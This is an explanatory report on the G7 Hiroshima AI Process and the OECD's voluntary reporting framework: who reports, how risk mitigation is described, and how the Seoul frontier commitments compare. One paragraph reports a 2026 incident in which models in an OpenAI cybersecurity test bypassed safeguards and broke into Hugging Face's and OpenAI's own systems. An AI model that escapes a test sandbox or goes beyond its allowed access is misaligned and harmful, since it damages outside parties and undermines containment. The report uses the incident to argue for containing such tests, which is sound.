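# International reporting frameworks for how frontier AI developers mitigate risk

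## The Hiroshima AI Process and its reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7 governments' joint work on advanced artificial intelligence, which covers the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, image generators and AI agents, and the products that companies build on them. It began in May 2023, when the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. Two of its results concern AI companies directly. The first is a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions (the Code), which the leaders issued in October 2023. The second is a questionnaire (the reporting framework) in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the Code, and so how they identify and reduce the risks of their AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the questionnaire, and opened version 1 in February 2025 and replaced it with version 2.0 in May 2026. Below, a "report" means one organisation's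 published answers.

The governments wrote the Code mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The reporting framework also includes many other organisations, from telecoms operators to a preparatory school.

### Two bodies without power over companies

Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* lists the G7's members as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, plus the European Union. The G7 is a forum with no power to pass laws. A different member holds the presidency each year and sets the agenda, and the leaders publish what they agree on in a statement. Companies must obey laws passed by these countries or the EU, but they have no legal obligation to follow a G7 statement.

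The OECD is a permanent organisation with its own staff. When OECD officials announced the reporting framework, they described the organisation as a global policy forum that works with over 100 countries. It compares policies, collects information and drafts standards addressed to governments. It has no authority to make private firms answer its questions.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" and leaves each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. It was designed as a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, supports the Process but has criticised its reliance on voluntary commitments. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima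 AI Process*, the group welcomed the first company reports in June 2025 but told the G7 leaders that such commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law. That criticism applies more to the member governments than to the questionnaire, since only the governments could have made anything compulsory.

### The 11 actions of the Code

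The leaders issued the Code on 30 October 2023, the date that European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) carries, together with a shorter companion list of guiding principles. In condensed form, they call on organisations to:

1. identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the whole life of an AI system, using both internal and independent external testing;
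2. find and mitigate vulnerabilities after release and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse;
3. publish what each advanced system can and cannot do, and what it is and is not suitable for;
4. share information and report incidents responsibly, among developers and with governments, civil society and academia;
5. develop, apply and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management;
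6. invest in security, including physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders;
7. deploy ways to authenticate AI-generated content and trace its origin, such as watermarks, where technically feasible;
8. give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks and to investment in mitigation;
9. give priority to AI systems that address major world problems, such as the climate crisis, global health and education;
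10. advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them;
11. take appropriate measures over the data that goes into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The actions vary more in detail than their short versions suggest. Under the first, the governments list specific dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; models that copy themselves or train other models; and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. Under the ninth, they refer more generally to digital literacy and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

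Nearly every action also carries a qualifier. Organisations should act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", or "as appropriate", or where it is feasible. The governments set no number, pass mark or date. Two developers could therefore do very different things and both claim in good faith to follow the Code. Readers learn little from a company's statement that it follows the Code unless they also know what the company did, which the later questionnaire covers.

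The third action concerns what the governments call "transparency reports", which are easy to confuse with reports under the reporting framework. A transparency report covers a particular AI system, including its test results and known limitations, and is due with each significant new release. A report under the framework describes an organisation and its practices. A company that releases six models in a year might publish six transparency reports and update its framework report once.

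### From a promise of monitoring to a questionnaire

In the Code, the governments also committed to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. It took 15 months to produce something usable. At Trento on 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's technology ministers devoted an annex of their declaration to the Hiroshima Process and called for tools to monitor how organisations that commit to the Code apply it. The G7's digital working group asked the OECD to do the work, and the leaders backed the plan at their summit in Apulia that June.

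According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from experts in business, academia, civil society and research institutes. It tested the questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. No organisations from France or Italy took part, although Italy held the G7 presidency. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities, research institutions, and AI compliance and auditing firms.

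The OECD presented the results to the G7 members on 18 September 2024. The drafters still wanted to map other AI reporting schemes so that companies would not have to report the same information twice, shorten the text, build an online form, and propose a brand that participating organisations could use. The members settled the questions and the basic procedure at the end of the year, and the OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, at the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

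According to CAIDP, the G7 ministers who met in Montréal in December 2025 asked the OECD to make the published reports easier for users to understand. The OECD ran another pilot, with organisations from seven countries, and launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting. According to OECD (2026), the new version separates three roles so that each organisation can concentrate on the questions that fit its own: model developers, which train a model; application developers, which build a product on one; and deployers, which put a system to use. The revisers also took account of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software tools with limited human direction, and replaced a purely free-text format with a mixture of tick-boxes and text. They most wanted to attract small and medium-sized firms.

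The G7 has since included the reporting framework in its discussions of frontier AI security. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, and *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the chair's statement. The French chair listed the framework among existing efforts worth drawing on, along with international standards bodies and a network of national institutes for AI measurement and evaluation. The chair also mentioned the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier models, but the ministers did not decide to create one. The cooperation with developers described in the statement remains voluntary.

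Governments outside the G7 can support the Process through the Friends Group, a voluntary group that Japan launched in May 2024. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, listed 57 countries and one region as members. By August 2026, the group had grown to 69 countries plus the European Union. Companies, international organisations and civil society groups can join the Partners' Community, which began in February 2025 to support those governments and had 52 members in October 2026. Joining it is separate from filing a report.

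### What a report contains and how it reaches the public

Both versions of the questionnaire have the same seven sections, though some of the questions inside them differ. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives the seven themes, which together cover the Code's 11 actions:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages those risks and keeps its information secure;
3. what it publishes about its advanced AI systems;
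4. how it governs itself internally and handles incidents;
5. how it authenticates AI-generated content and lets others trace its origin;
6. what research and investment it puts into making AI safer and reducing risks to society;
7. what it does to further the interests of people and the world at large.

Some themes correspond closely to a single action in the Code. Content authentication is the seventh action, and research and investment is the eighth. The actions on technical standards and data protection have no theme of their own, so a reader who wants to know how a company treats personal data in training has to look through the broader sections.

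An organisation that chooses to take part fills in the questionnaire on the OECD's online platform and submits it. The OECD then publishes the answers on its website, where anyone can read them for free, but does not certify them. Under version 2.0, an organisation can also refer to entries in the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, a public collection of instruments for building and testing AI systems, and can add its own tools.

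Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has written a guide for new participants. According to the ministry's summary, *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, the guide translates each question, explains its purpose and describes how earlier participants tended to answer. The ministry drew the guide's common points and best practices from version 1 reports. Seeing how others answered may help a Japanese company write a fuller report, but it may also make the report sound more like earlier ones.

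Organisations can submit reports at any time of year. The OECD invites them to update their reports annually but does not require it. The OECD's announced deadlines apply only to particular batches of reports. The first was 15 April 2025, for the inaugural reports. For version 2.0, the OECD initially encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analytical review. In November 2026, it announced that reports received by 15 January 2027 will inform its next analysis.

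### How many reports there are

Published totals differ in what they count. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which accompanied the first publication in April 2025, lists 19 organisations. A twentieth had joined by June, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the OECD analysed those 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025). The ministry's *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026), a status paper for a Japanese government panel, records the first round's later growth. There were 25 reports by 16 February 2026, up from 24 at the panel's meeting of 2 December 2025, after the Indian company Infosys was added. The total was still 25 in May 2026, when version 2.0 replaced the original questionnaire.

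| Reports | What the figure counts | When | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | First publication | April 2025 | OECD |
| 20 | Reports in the OECD's first analysis | Submitted by June 2025, analysed in September 2025 | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| 24 | First round so far | Around the end of November 2025 | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
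| 25 | Whole first round | February 2026, unchanged in May 2026 | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| 31 | Reports under version 2.0 | Submitted June to September 2026 | OECD |

The 2025 paper, the first analysis of the reports, covered 20 organisations, so each company accounts for five percentage points in its results. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the institution's own introduction to the scheme, says the paper analysed 25 reports, but the twenty-fifth arrived at least two months after the paper appeared.

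Adding the 25 organisations in the first round to the 31 in the second would very probably count some twice, because Fujitsu, Microsoft, OpenAI and other first-round participants pledged to report again under version 2.0. The two rounds are also hard to compare. 春夏冬 finds an increase of 12 by comparing the 31 with the 19 in the first publication, but the increase over the complete first round is six. However, the first round stayed open for more than a year, while the 31 reports came in over four months.

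Pledges are an even poorer guide to who will report. Of the 13 companies that promised in February 2025 to complete the questionnaire, all but Amazon were in the first publication. More than 50 organisations, again including Amazon, had pledged by the launch of version 2.0, well above the number of reports the OECD had received four months later. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an account of that launch in the French trade publication Alliancy, called the first-year total of 25 reports modest for an initiative backed by the main G7 economies. That is fair on numbers alone, but it also matters who reports, and 25 reports that included every frontier developer would be more useful to a reader than 200 that included none.

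## Which organisations the framework covers

### What counts as an advanced AI system

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework is open to organisations that develop, provide or deploy "advanced AI systems". The OECD defines these as machine-based systems that work out from their inputs what outputs to produce, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, where those outputs can affect the physical world or a virtual environment. The definition is given in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology review the first round of reporting.

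This definition is almost the same as the OECD's general definition of an AI system. The word "advanced" adds no further condition, such as a minimum size, cost or ability. A spam filter therefore qualifies as well as a chatbot, because it infers from the text of an email whether the message is unwanted. The G7 governments used the term more narrowly in the Code, to mean the most advanced systems, including the most advanced foundation models (models that can serve many different purposes). But they were not consistent about who should take part. As Bogen and colleagues point out, the founding G7 documents also mention deployers, universities, civil society and public bodies, which gave the OECD some grounds for opening the questionnaire widely.

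Lawmakers have mostly identified frontier developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. Developers of models above either threshold have legal duties that the reporting framework does not impose.

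Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a poorer one as better training methods get more capability out of each operation. The alternative is to define the frontier directly by capability. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition keeps up with the field, but someone has to judge which models meet it.

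The OECD's definition includes companies that only build products on other firms' models, but these companies would normally fall outside the EU and California thresholds, however many people use their products.

### Who has reported

Bogen and colleagues counted 24 reports in late November 2025. By the OECD's size classes, 18 came from large organisations (250 or more employees), three from medium-sized ones (50 to 249), none from small ones (10 to 49) and three from micro enterprises (fewer than 10). Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach.

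For 2026, the OECD's public list of reports gives each organisation's country but not its size. Version 2.0 does ask about size, but the question is optional. A count of the list by country shows how far the membership shifted between the two rounds:

| Country | 24 reports, to late November 2025 | 31 reports, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
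| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 4 (Denmark, Israel, Romania, South Korea) | 4 (India, Luxembourg, Romania, South Korea) |

France's rise is probably due in large part to its G7 presidency and the launch of version 2.0 in Paris. The French participants include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and several much smaller companies.

Of the 25 organisations in the complete first round, 16 appear to have reported again by September 2026. Nine did not, including SoftBank, Preferred Networks and the Israeli model developer AI21. With 15 newcomers, the two rounds cover 40 different organisations. Four more reports from France, Japan, South Korea and the United States arrived in November 2026.

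The pledges of May 2026 have so far been a weak predictor of which organisations report. Only about 20 of the more than 50 organisations on the OECD's pledge list had a published report by 19 November, while Hitachi, NTT and several others reported without being on the list.

### Which frontier developers have reported

| Developer | First round | Version 2.0, to 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, April 2025 | Yes |
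| Anthropic | Yes, April 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Yes, April 2025 | Very probably |
| Microsoft | Yes, April 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, October 2025 | No, though it pledged |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Chinese developers | No | No |

Anthropic was not on the pledge list, but its report is dated the second quarter of 2026, earlier than those from OpenAI and Microsoft. The text version of the OECD's list has one unnamed American entry in each round. The 2025 entry has the same date, 18 April, as Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), so the 2026 entry is very probably Google's as well.

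Amazon was late in the first round too, publishing its report on 31 October, more than eight months after its pledge. In January 2026, the OECD's participation terms required a new report at least every 12 months and allowed the OECD to remove an organisation from its branded list for missing that deadline. When the OECD launched version 2.0, however, it only invited yearly updates.

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops foundation models for businesses and governments, reported for the first time in 2026. Whether it counts as a frontier developer depends on the definition used. If it is not counted as one, four of the 31 reports came from frontier developers, assuming that the nameless entry is Google's, compared with five of 25 in the first round. The scheme has therefore kept most of its original frontier developers, but almost all of its growth has come from other kinds of organisation.

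Meta and xAI are the most important absences among the companies eligible to join. Both meet the residence rule because they are American, but neither has reported in either round. Readers therefore can't use the framework's reports to compare how these two companies and other leading American developers handle dangerous capabilities.

### Where an organisation must be based

Under the OECD's terms, an organisation must be based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of three conditions:

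- it is a member of the OECD;
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental partnership that now works jointly with the OECD;
- it has adhered to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles that governments outside the OECD can also sign up to.

Infosys qualifies under the second condition because India belongs to GPAI. China meets none of the three conditions, so developers based there, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, could not report. Their absence is therefore no evidence of how willing they are to be open, whereas Meta and xAI could have reported and chose not to.

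The rule also excludes some of the Process's supporters. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 countries in the Friends Group could not take part: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus were uncertain cases, because the EU has adhered to the Recommendation as an institution and this may cover organisations in its member states. Indonesia and Thailand had applied to join the OECD, and membership would make their organisations eligible. The researchers recommended opening the framework to every Friends Group country, noting the AI development under way in Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the Emirates.

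The exclusion probably still holds for most of the 13. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a set of questions and answers for participants, still requires an eligible jurisdiction, and none of the reports published up to 19 November 2026 comes from an organisation in any of the 13 countries. The number of excluded countries may even have risen, because the Friends Group has gained members since the researchers counted. The exclusion is odd, given that these governments want the framework to become a global standard, and it would be easy to fix, since admitting a Nigerian start-up would require little more of the OECD than publishing another report.

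### The three roles in version 2.0

Version 1 of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, opened with a question about how the organisation classifies risks. It had no question about what the organisation does with AI or how large it is. Every participant had to answer every question, including one about how it protects unreleased model weights. Weights are the numerical values that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy of the model, and most organisations that use AI have no unreleased weights to protect.

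The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* first asks whether the respondent is a model developer, an application developer or a deployer. It describes deployers as typically having day-to-day control over the application. Respondents can tick more than one role, so an organisation that trains a model, sells a chatbot built on it and has its own staff use the chatbot should tick all three. There is also an "other" box. No role has a threshold of compute or ability, so a five-person company that trains a small model to transcribe medical dictation is a model developer, as OpenAI is.

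The OECD uses one questionnaire for all three roles. Above each question it marks the roles for which it recommends an answer, and others may respond where relevant. Of the first 11 numbered questions, which cover identifying and managing risk, it recommends that all three roles answer seven and that only the two kinds of developer answer the other four. Those four concern ways to exchange reports of incidents and vulnerabilities with outsiders, rewards for people who disclose them, the security of testing, and intellectual property.

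The OECD's allocation of questions is debatable in places. Deployers will often be the first to notice that a system has misbehaved, yet the OECD does not specifically recommend that they answer the question about passing on reports of misbehaviour. It does ask them how they use incident reports after deployment. The OECD puts the question about severe risk to every organisation. A frontier developer might answer with the capability thresholds at which it adds safeguards, and a deployer with a scale of how serious and reversible a harm would be. The OECD accepts either, and an organisation without formal thresholds may describe how it makes decisions.

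### Three awkward participants

TELUS Digital, a Canadian digital services company, filed a 43-page report in 2025. Only Microsoft's, at 60 pages, was longer in Bogen and colleagues' page counts. Yet TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable", saying that it does not deploy advanced AI systems. The OECD defines the term so broadly that this claim would be surprising from almost any modern technology company. TELUS Digital seems to have read "advanced" as most people would, and as the G7 leaders did in the Code. This suggests that the definition of the framework's central term was unclear even to a participant willing to write 43 pages. The term is just as broad in version 2.0, but the role boxes reduce the problem by letting an organisation describe what it does without first deciding whether its systems are advanced.

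Data Privacy and AI, a German micro enterprise, used its report to outline how it advises clients, according to Bogen and colleagues. The nine-page report was the shortest of the 24. It therefore describes advice rather than the firm's own risk mitigation, and readers cannot tell from it whether any client followed the advice. The firm reported again in 2026. Consultants know much about how companies manage AI risk, but their knowledge would fit better in the guidance that accompanies the questionnaire than among the reports.

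The third case is Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which was on the May 2026 pledge list alongside OpenAI and has reported in both rounds. Its 2025 report ran to 14 pages, four more than Anthropic's. The school is a deployer because it uses AI tools. It decides which tools its pupils may use, what personal data goes into them and who checks the results, and parents have good reason to want to know about these decisions. The school belongs in a register of organisations that use AI responsibly, but its report has no bearing on whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

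### How wide the scope should be

The best argument for including deployers is that they control risks the model developer cannot see. If a company connects an AI agent to its email and payment systems, the danger depends partly on how much money the agent can move, which documents it can read and whether an employee has to approve a transfer. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly, but only the company knows these details.

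The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) found that 26 of the 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents. Only eight of the 26 described risk assessments that cover the agent's tools, data, memory and connections as well as the model, and one of the eight was a micro enterprise. A framework for frontier developers alone would have missed most of what smaller companies have learned about assessing agents.

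Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, has also made an economic case for wide participation. According to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), he expects reports from a broad range of organisations to help firms of all sizes adopt AI. That may well be true, but it is an argument for promoting AI and doesn't show that wide participation makes AI safer.

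One argument against the wide scope is that the gravest risks are unevenly distributed across organisations. The dangers that the G7 leaders listed in the Code, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves, depend mainly on what a model can do. The developer decides how to train the model, which tests it must pass and whether to release it. A careful deployer can protect its own customers, but it cannot stop others from misusing the same model elsewhere. For these risks, a missing report from a frontier developer matters more than dozens of additional reports from companies that use its products.

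A wide membership also makes the OECD's statistics less informative about frontier developers. They were four or five of the 31 participants, so most totals mainly describe other organisations. In the same analysis, the OECD found that 20 of the 26 organisations with agents (77%) had specific practices for identifying the risks those agents create. That percentage doesn't show whether the other six were all small businesses or included every frontier developer in the round.

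None of this shows that admitting schools and transport operators has driven any frontier developer away, and four of the five from the first round seem to have come back after the OECD widened its appeal. But readers now have to find the few reports that concern the most capable models. The OECD could make this much easier by letting people sort the reports by role and size, as Bogen and colleagues recommended in January 2026. It now collects the roles, but in late November people could still search its list only by keyword, country and reporting period.

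## What counts as risk mitigation

A transport operator and a frontier developer may both report that they mitigate the risks of their AI when one has changed a system so that it can do less harm and the other has written a policy, run a test or set up a committee. All of these can be useful, but only changing the system or how people use it reduces a risk directly.

### Five parts of an answer about risk

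A full answer about any one risk has five parts, shown here with an invented bank that offers its customers a chatbot.

| Part | What it is | The bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A harm that could happen, and how | The chatbot shows one customer another customer's account details |
| Test | A way to find out how likely or how bad the harm is | Staff try 500 prompts designed to extract other people's details |
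| Risk mitigation measure | A step that makes the harm less likely or less severe | The chatbot can open only the records of the customer who has logged in |
| Governance process | How the organisation decides on measures, and who answers for them | The head of data protection must approve the chatbot before launch |
| Remaining risk | What can still go wrong with the measure in place | A thief with a customer's password can still see that customer's details |

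Tests and mitigation measures are the easiest to confuse. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, is a test, though company documents often list it as a safeguard. If a red team finds 40 weaknesses and the company fixes none of them, the company knows more about the risk but has not reduced it.

Governance reduces risk less directly than a filter does. A committee that can stop a launch may do more for safety than any filter, but only through its decisions. If a report describes the committee's members and meeting schedule but none of its decisions, readers cannot tell whether the committee has ever changed anything.

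Some practices belong in more than one row. Monitoring how people use a model is a test if the company only counts suspicious requests, but it is part of a measure if the company also suspends accounts because of them. A capability threshold belongs under governance because it is a rule for deciding when to add measures. Withholding a model from release is a measure that is very effective against misuse by the public but does not prevent theft.

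Remaining risk is the easiest part for organisations to leave out. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance as separate steps. In the acceptance step, which the G7's Code lacks, somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

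### What the Code and the questionnaires ask for

Three of the Code's 11 actions deal most directly with mitigation. The first covers risks before and during release, the second covers vulnerabilities and misuse after release, and the sixth covers security.

In the first action, the governments cover risks, tests and measures, and ask developers to mitigate whatever the tests reveal. They say developers should test a system at several points in its life, above all before release. The aim is for systems not to pose "unreasonable risks". This is the closest the governments come to setting a standard for the risk that remains after mitigation, but they don't define "unreasonable".

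The governments also want developers to test in secure environments, and an incident in July 2026 showed why. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI later announced that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had bypassed safeguards and broken into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), an article on the Greek news site topontiki.gr. The test itself harmed an outside company, so a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities also needs measures to contain the tests. If it reports that it tests for cyber capabilities but has no such measures, its answer is incomplete.

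In version 1 of the questionnaire, the OECD turned the first action into questions about how an organisation classifies, identifies and evaluates risks, how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development, and whether it brings in outside experts. In the section on managing risk, it asked what steps the organisation takes to address risks and how testing informs those steps. The last question was the most useful because a good answer would connect a test to a mitigation measure. However, an organisation could answer it in general terms, without naming any risk it had found or any change it had made.

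Under the second action, the governments ask organisations to watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release and to act on what they find. Most of the suggested practices, such as rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses and keeping records of incidents, help developers learn about problems. Developers mitigate the risk afterwards, when they retrain the model, block a type of request or close an account.

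How much a developer can do after release depends on how it released the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter at any time. One that has published the weights cannot recall the copies or force their owners to update them, so nearly all of its measures have to come before release. Two developers could therefore give identical answers about monitoring but have very different power to act on what they see.

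The OECD's version 1 questions on this action also tended to focus on finding risks and vulnerabilities. The OECD asked whether organisations use incident reports to identify risks, whether a diverse range of people can report vulnerabilities, and whether there are incentives for doing so. It kept questions on incident reports and rewards for disclosure in version 2.0.

The governments describe measures most concretely under the sixth action. They suggest limiting access to model weights, storing the weights in a secure environment, reviewing security regularly and running a programme to detect insider threats. The OECD followed this list closely in version 1, asking about insiders, access to unreleased weights, how the organisation manages vulnerabilities and how often it reviews its security.

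These security questions matter because anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or account rules, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Theft would undo most of the measures the developer describes in the rest of its report. Developers also have more reason to be brief about security than about any other topic, because details of their defences would help an attacker.

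Across the three actions, an organisation answering version 1 had to report on risks, tests, measures and governance. The OECD did not ask it to state what risk remained after the measures, or which measure addressed which risk.

### Severe risks and AI agents in version 2.0

Version 2.0 goes further on severe risks. The OECD accepts two kinds of answer from developers and deployers, capability thresholds and scales of harm, which measure different things. A developer might set a capability threshold at the point where a model gives a person without scientific training substantial help in producing a known pathogen. It can test for this before release without knowing who the customers will be. On a scale of harm, a hospital might classify an error as severe if it could kill a patient or if staff could not reverse it within an hour. Severity then depends on where the hospital uses the system,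 because a model that is harmless in the billing department could be dangerous in intensive care.

Neither kind of threshold reduces a risk by itself. A reader also needs to know whether the organisation delays the release, adds a safeguard or only informs a senior manager when a system reaches the threshold. The option of describing how decisions are made, without formal thresholds, is sensible for a company of eight people. A frontier developer that took this option would describe its governance without answering the question about severe harm.

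The difference between assessing a risk and reducing it is easier to see with AI agents. Many of the best measures are outside the model, such as company limits on an agent's access and spending, and logs that let staff trace and undo mistakes.

Suppose a retailer lets an agent approve refunds of up to €50. The risk is that customers trick the agent into paying refunds they are not owed, and the cap is a mitigation measure because it limits each loss. The remaining risk is that someone will discover the cap and make 200 claims for €49 each, which would cost the retailer €9,800. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce that risk. The retailer could work this out without knowing how the developer trained the model.

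The OECD's figure of 20 out of 26 organisations covers only practices for identifying the risks of agents. An organisation can identify the refund problem in detail without setting a cap.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, seven months after the G7 leaders issued the Code, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These are also voluntary, but they are narrower and more demanding. Each developer that signs promises to:

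- assess the severe risks its frontier models could pose, including before release;
- set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless it mitigates them adequately;
- explain how it will find and apply measures to keep the risks below the thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- in the extreme, not develop or release a model at all if no measure can keep the risks below the thresholds.

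Under the fourth promise, developers agree to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk to be below the threshold. The commitments therefore cover all five parts, including the one the OECD left out of version 1.

Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI joined later. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By the end of 2025, at least 12 of the 20 had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

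This list includes some developers missing from the OECD's. Meta and xAI are absent from the reporting framework but have published safety frameworks. The Seoul commitments also don't restrict where signatories are based, so they include three Chinese developers (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). For the few companies at the frontier, readers will often learn more about severe risks from the companies' safety frameworks than from the OECD's website.

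The main difference between the two schemes is that organisations describe their practices under the reporting framework, while developers say in advance what they will do in particular situations under the Seoul commitments. For example, a developer might report that it tests its models for cyber capabilities and applies appropriate safeguards, which could stay true whatever its next model can do. Another might promise that if a model can break into well-defended networks without human help, it will give access only to customers it has vetted. If such a model later went on general sale, outsiders could point to a broken promise.

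Companies also differ in how they handle the last part, the decision to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both make this decision themselves. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an online essay comparing company frameworks, OpenAI's leadership accepts the remaining risk after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, whereas Google DeepMind makes acceptance a more formal step between evaluating a model and deploying it.

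Under the commitments, each developer writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them later, and the governments did not say how to measure whether mitigation is "adequate". A company could set its thresholds so far above what current models can do that it would not need to add any mitigations. Because the commitments concern only severe risks from frontier models, a signatory can meet them all and still sell a product that discriminates against job applicants. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers both everyday harms like this and the employer that uses the product.

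### How G7 ministers described frontier risks in 2026

The G7's digital ministers have moved closer to the Seoul approach in the risks they name, but less so in what they ask companies to do about them. In their declaration, issued in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after version 2.0 launched, they refer to danger from design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities in the system itself and from misuse by malicious actors. Under misuse, they single out cyber activities and "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They leave out nuclear weapons and self-copying models, both of which the G7 leaders had included in the Code in 2023.

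The ministers commended the revised reporting framework as a platform for bringing different approaches to risk assessment, reporting and "mitigation assessment" closer together. They also promised to discuss how to make AI risk assessment frameworks easier to understand and compare. Those discussions would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national bodies that study how to test AI. These plans mostly concern how to assess risks and mitigation, and the ministers named no measure that a frontier developer should adopt.

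As 春夏冬 reports from the Japanese government's provisional translation, the French chair's statement from the online meeting of 20 October again separates misuse from risks that arise in the model. The kinds of misuse are the same as in May, but the risks in the model now include unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct or stop the system.

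The ministers also discussed measures that providers of frontier models could take to identify, assess and mitigate risks at every stage of development, both before and after a model goes on the market. This is close to the Code's first action. Acting before release matters most for loss of control. A developer can block misuse by monitoring its customers, but safeguards that begin at release come too late for a model that might behave in unintended ways during training or internal testing, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

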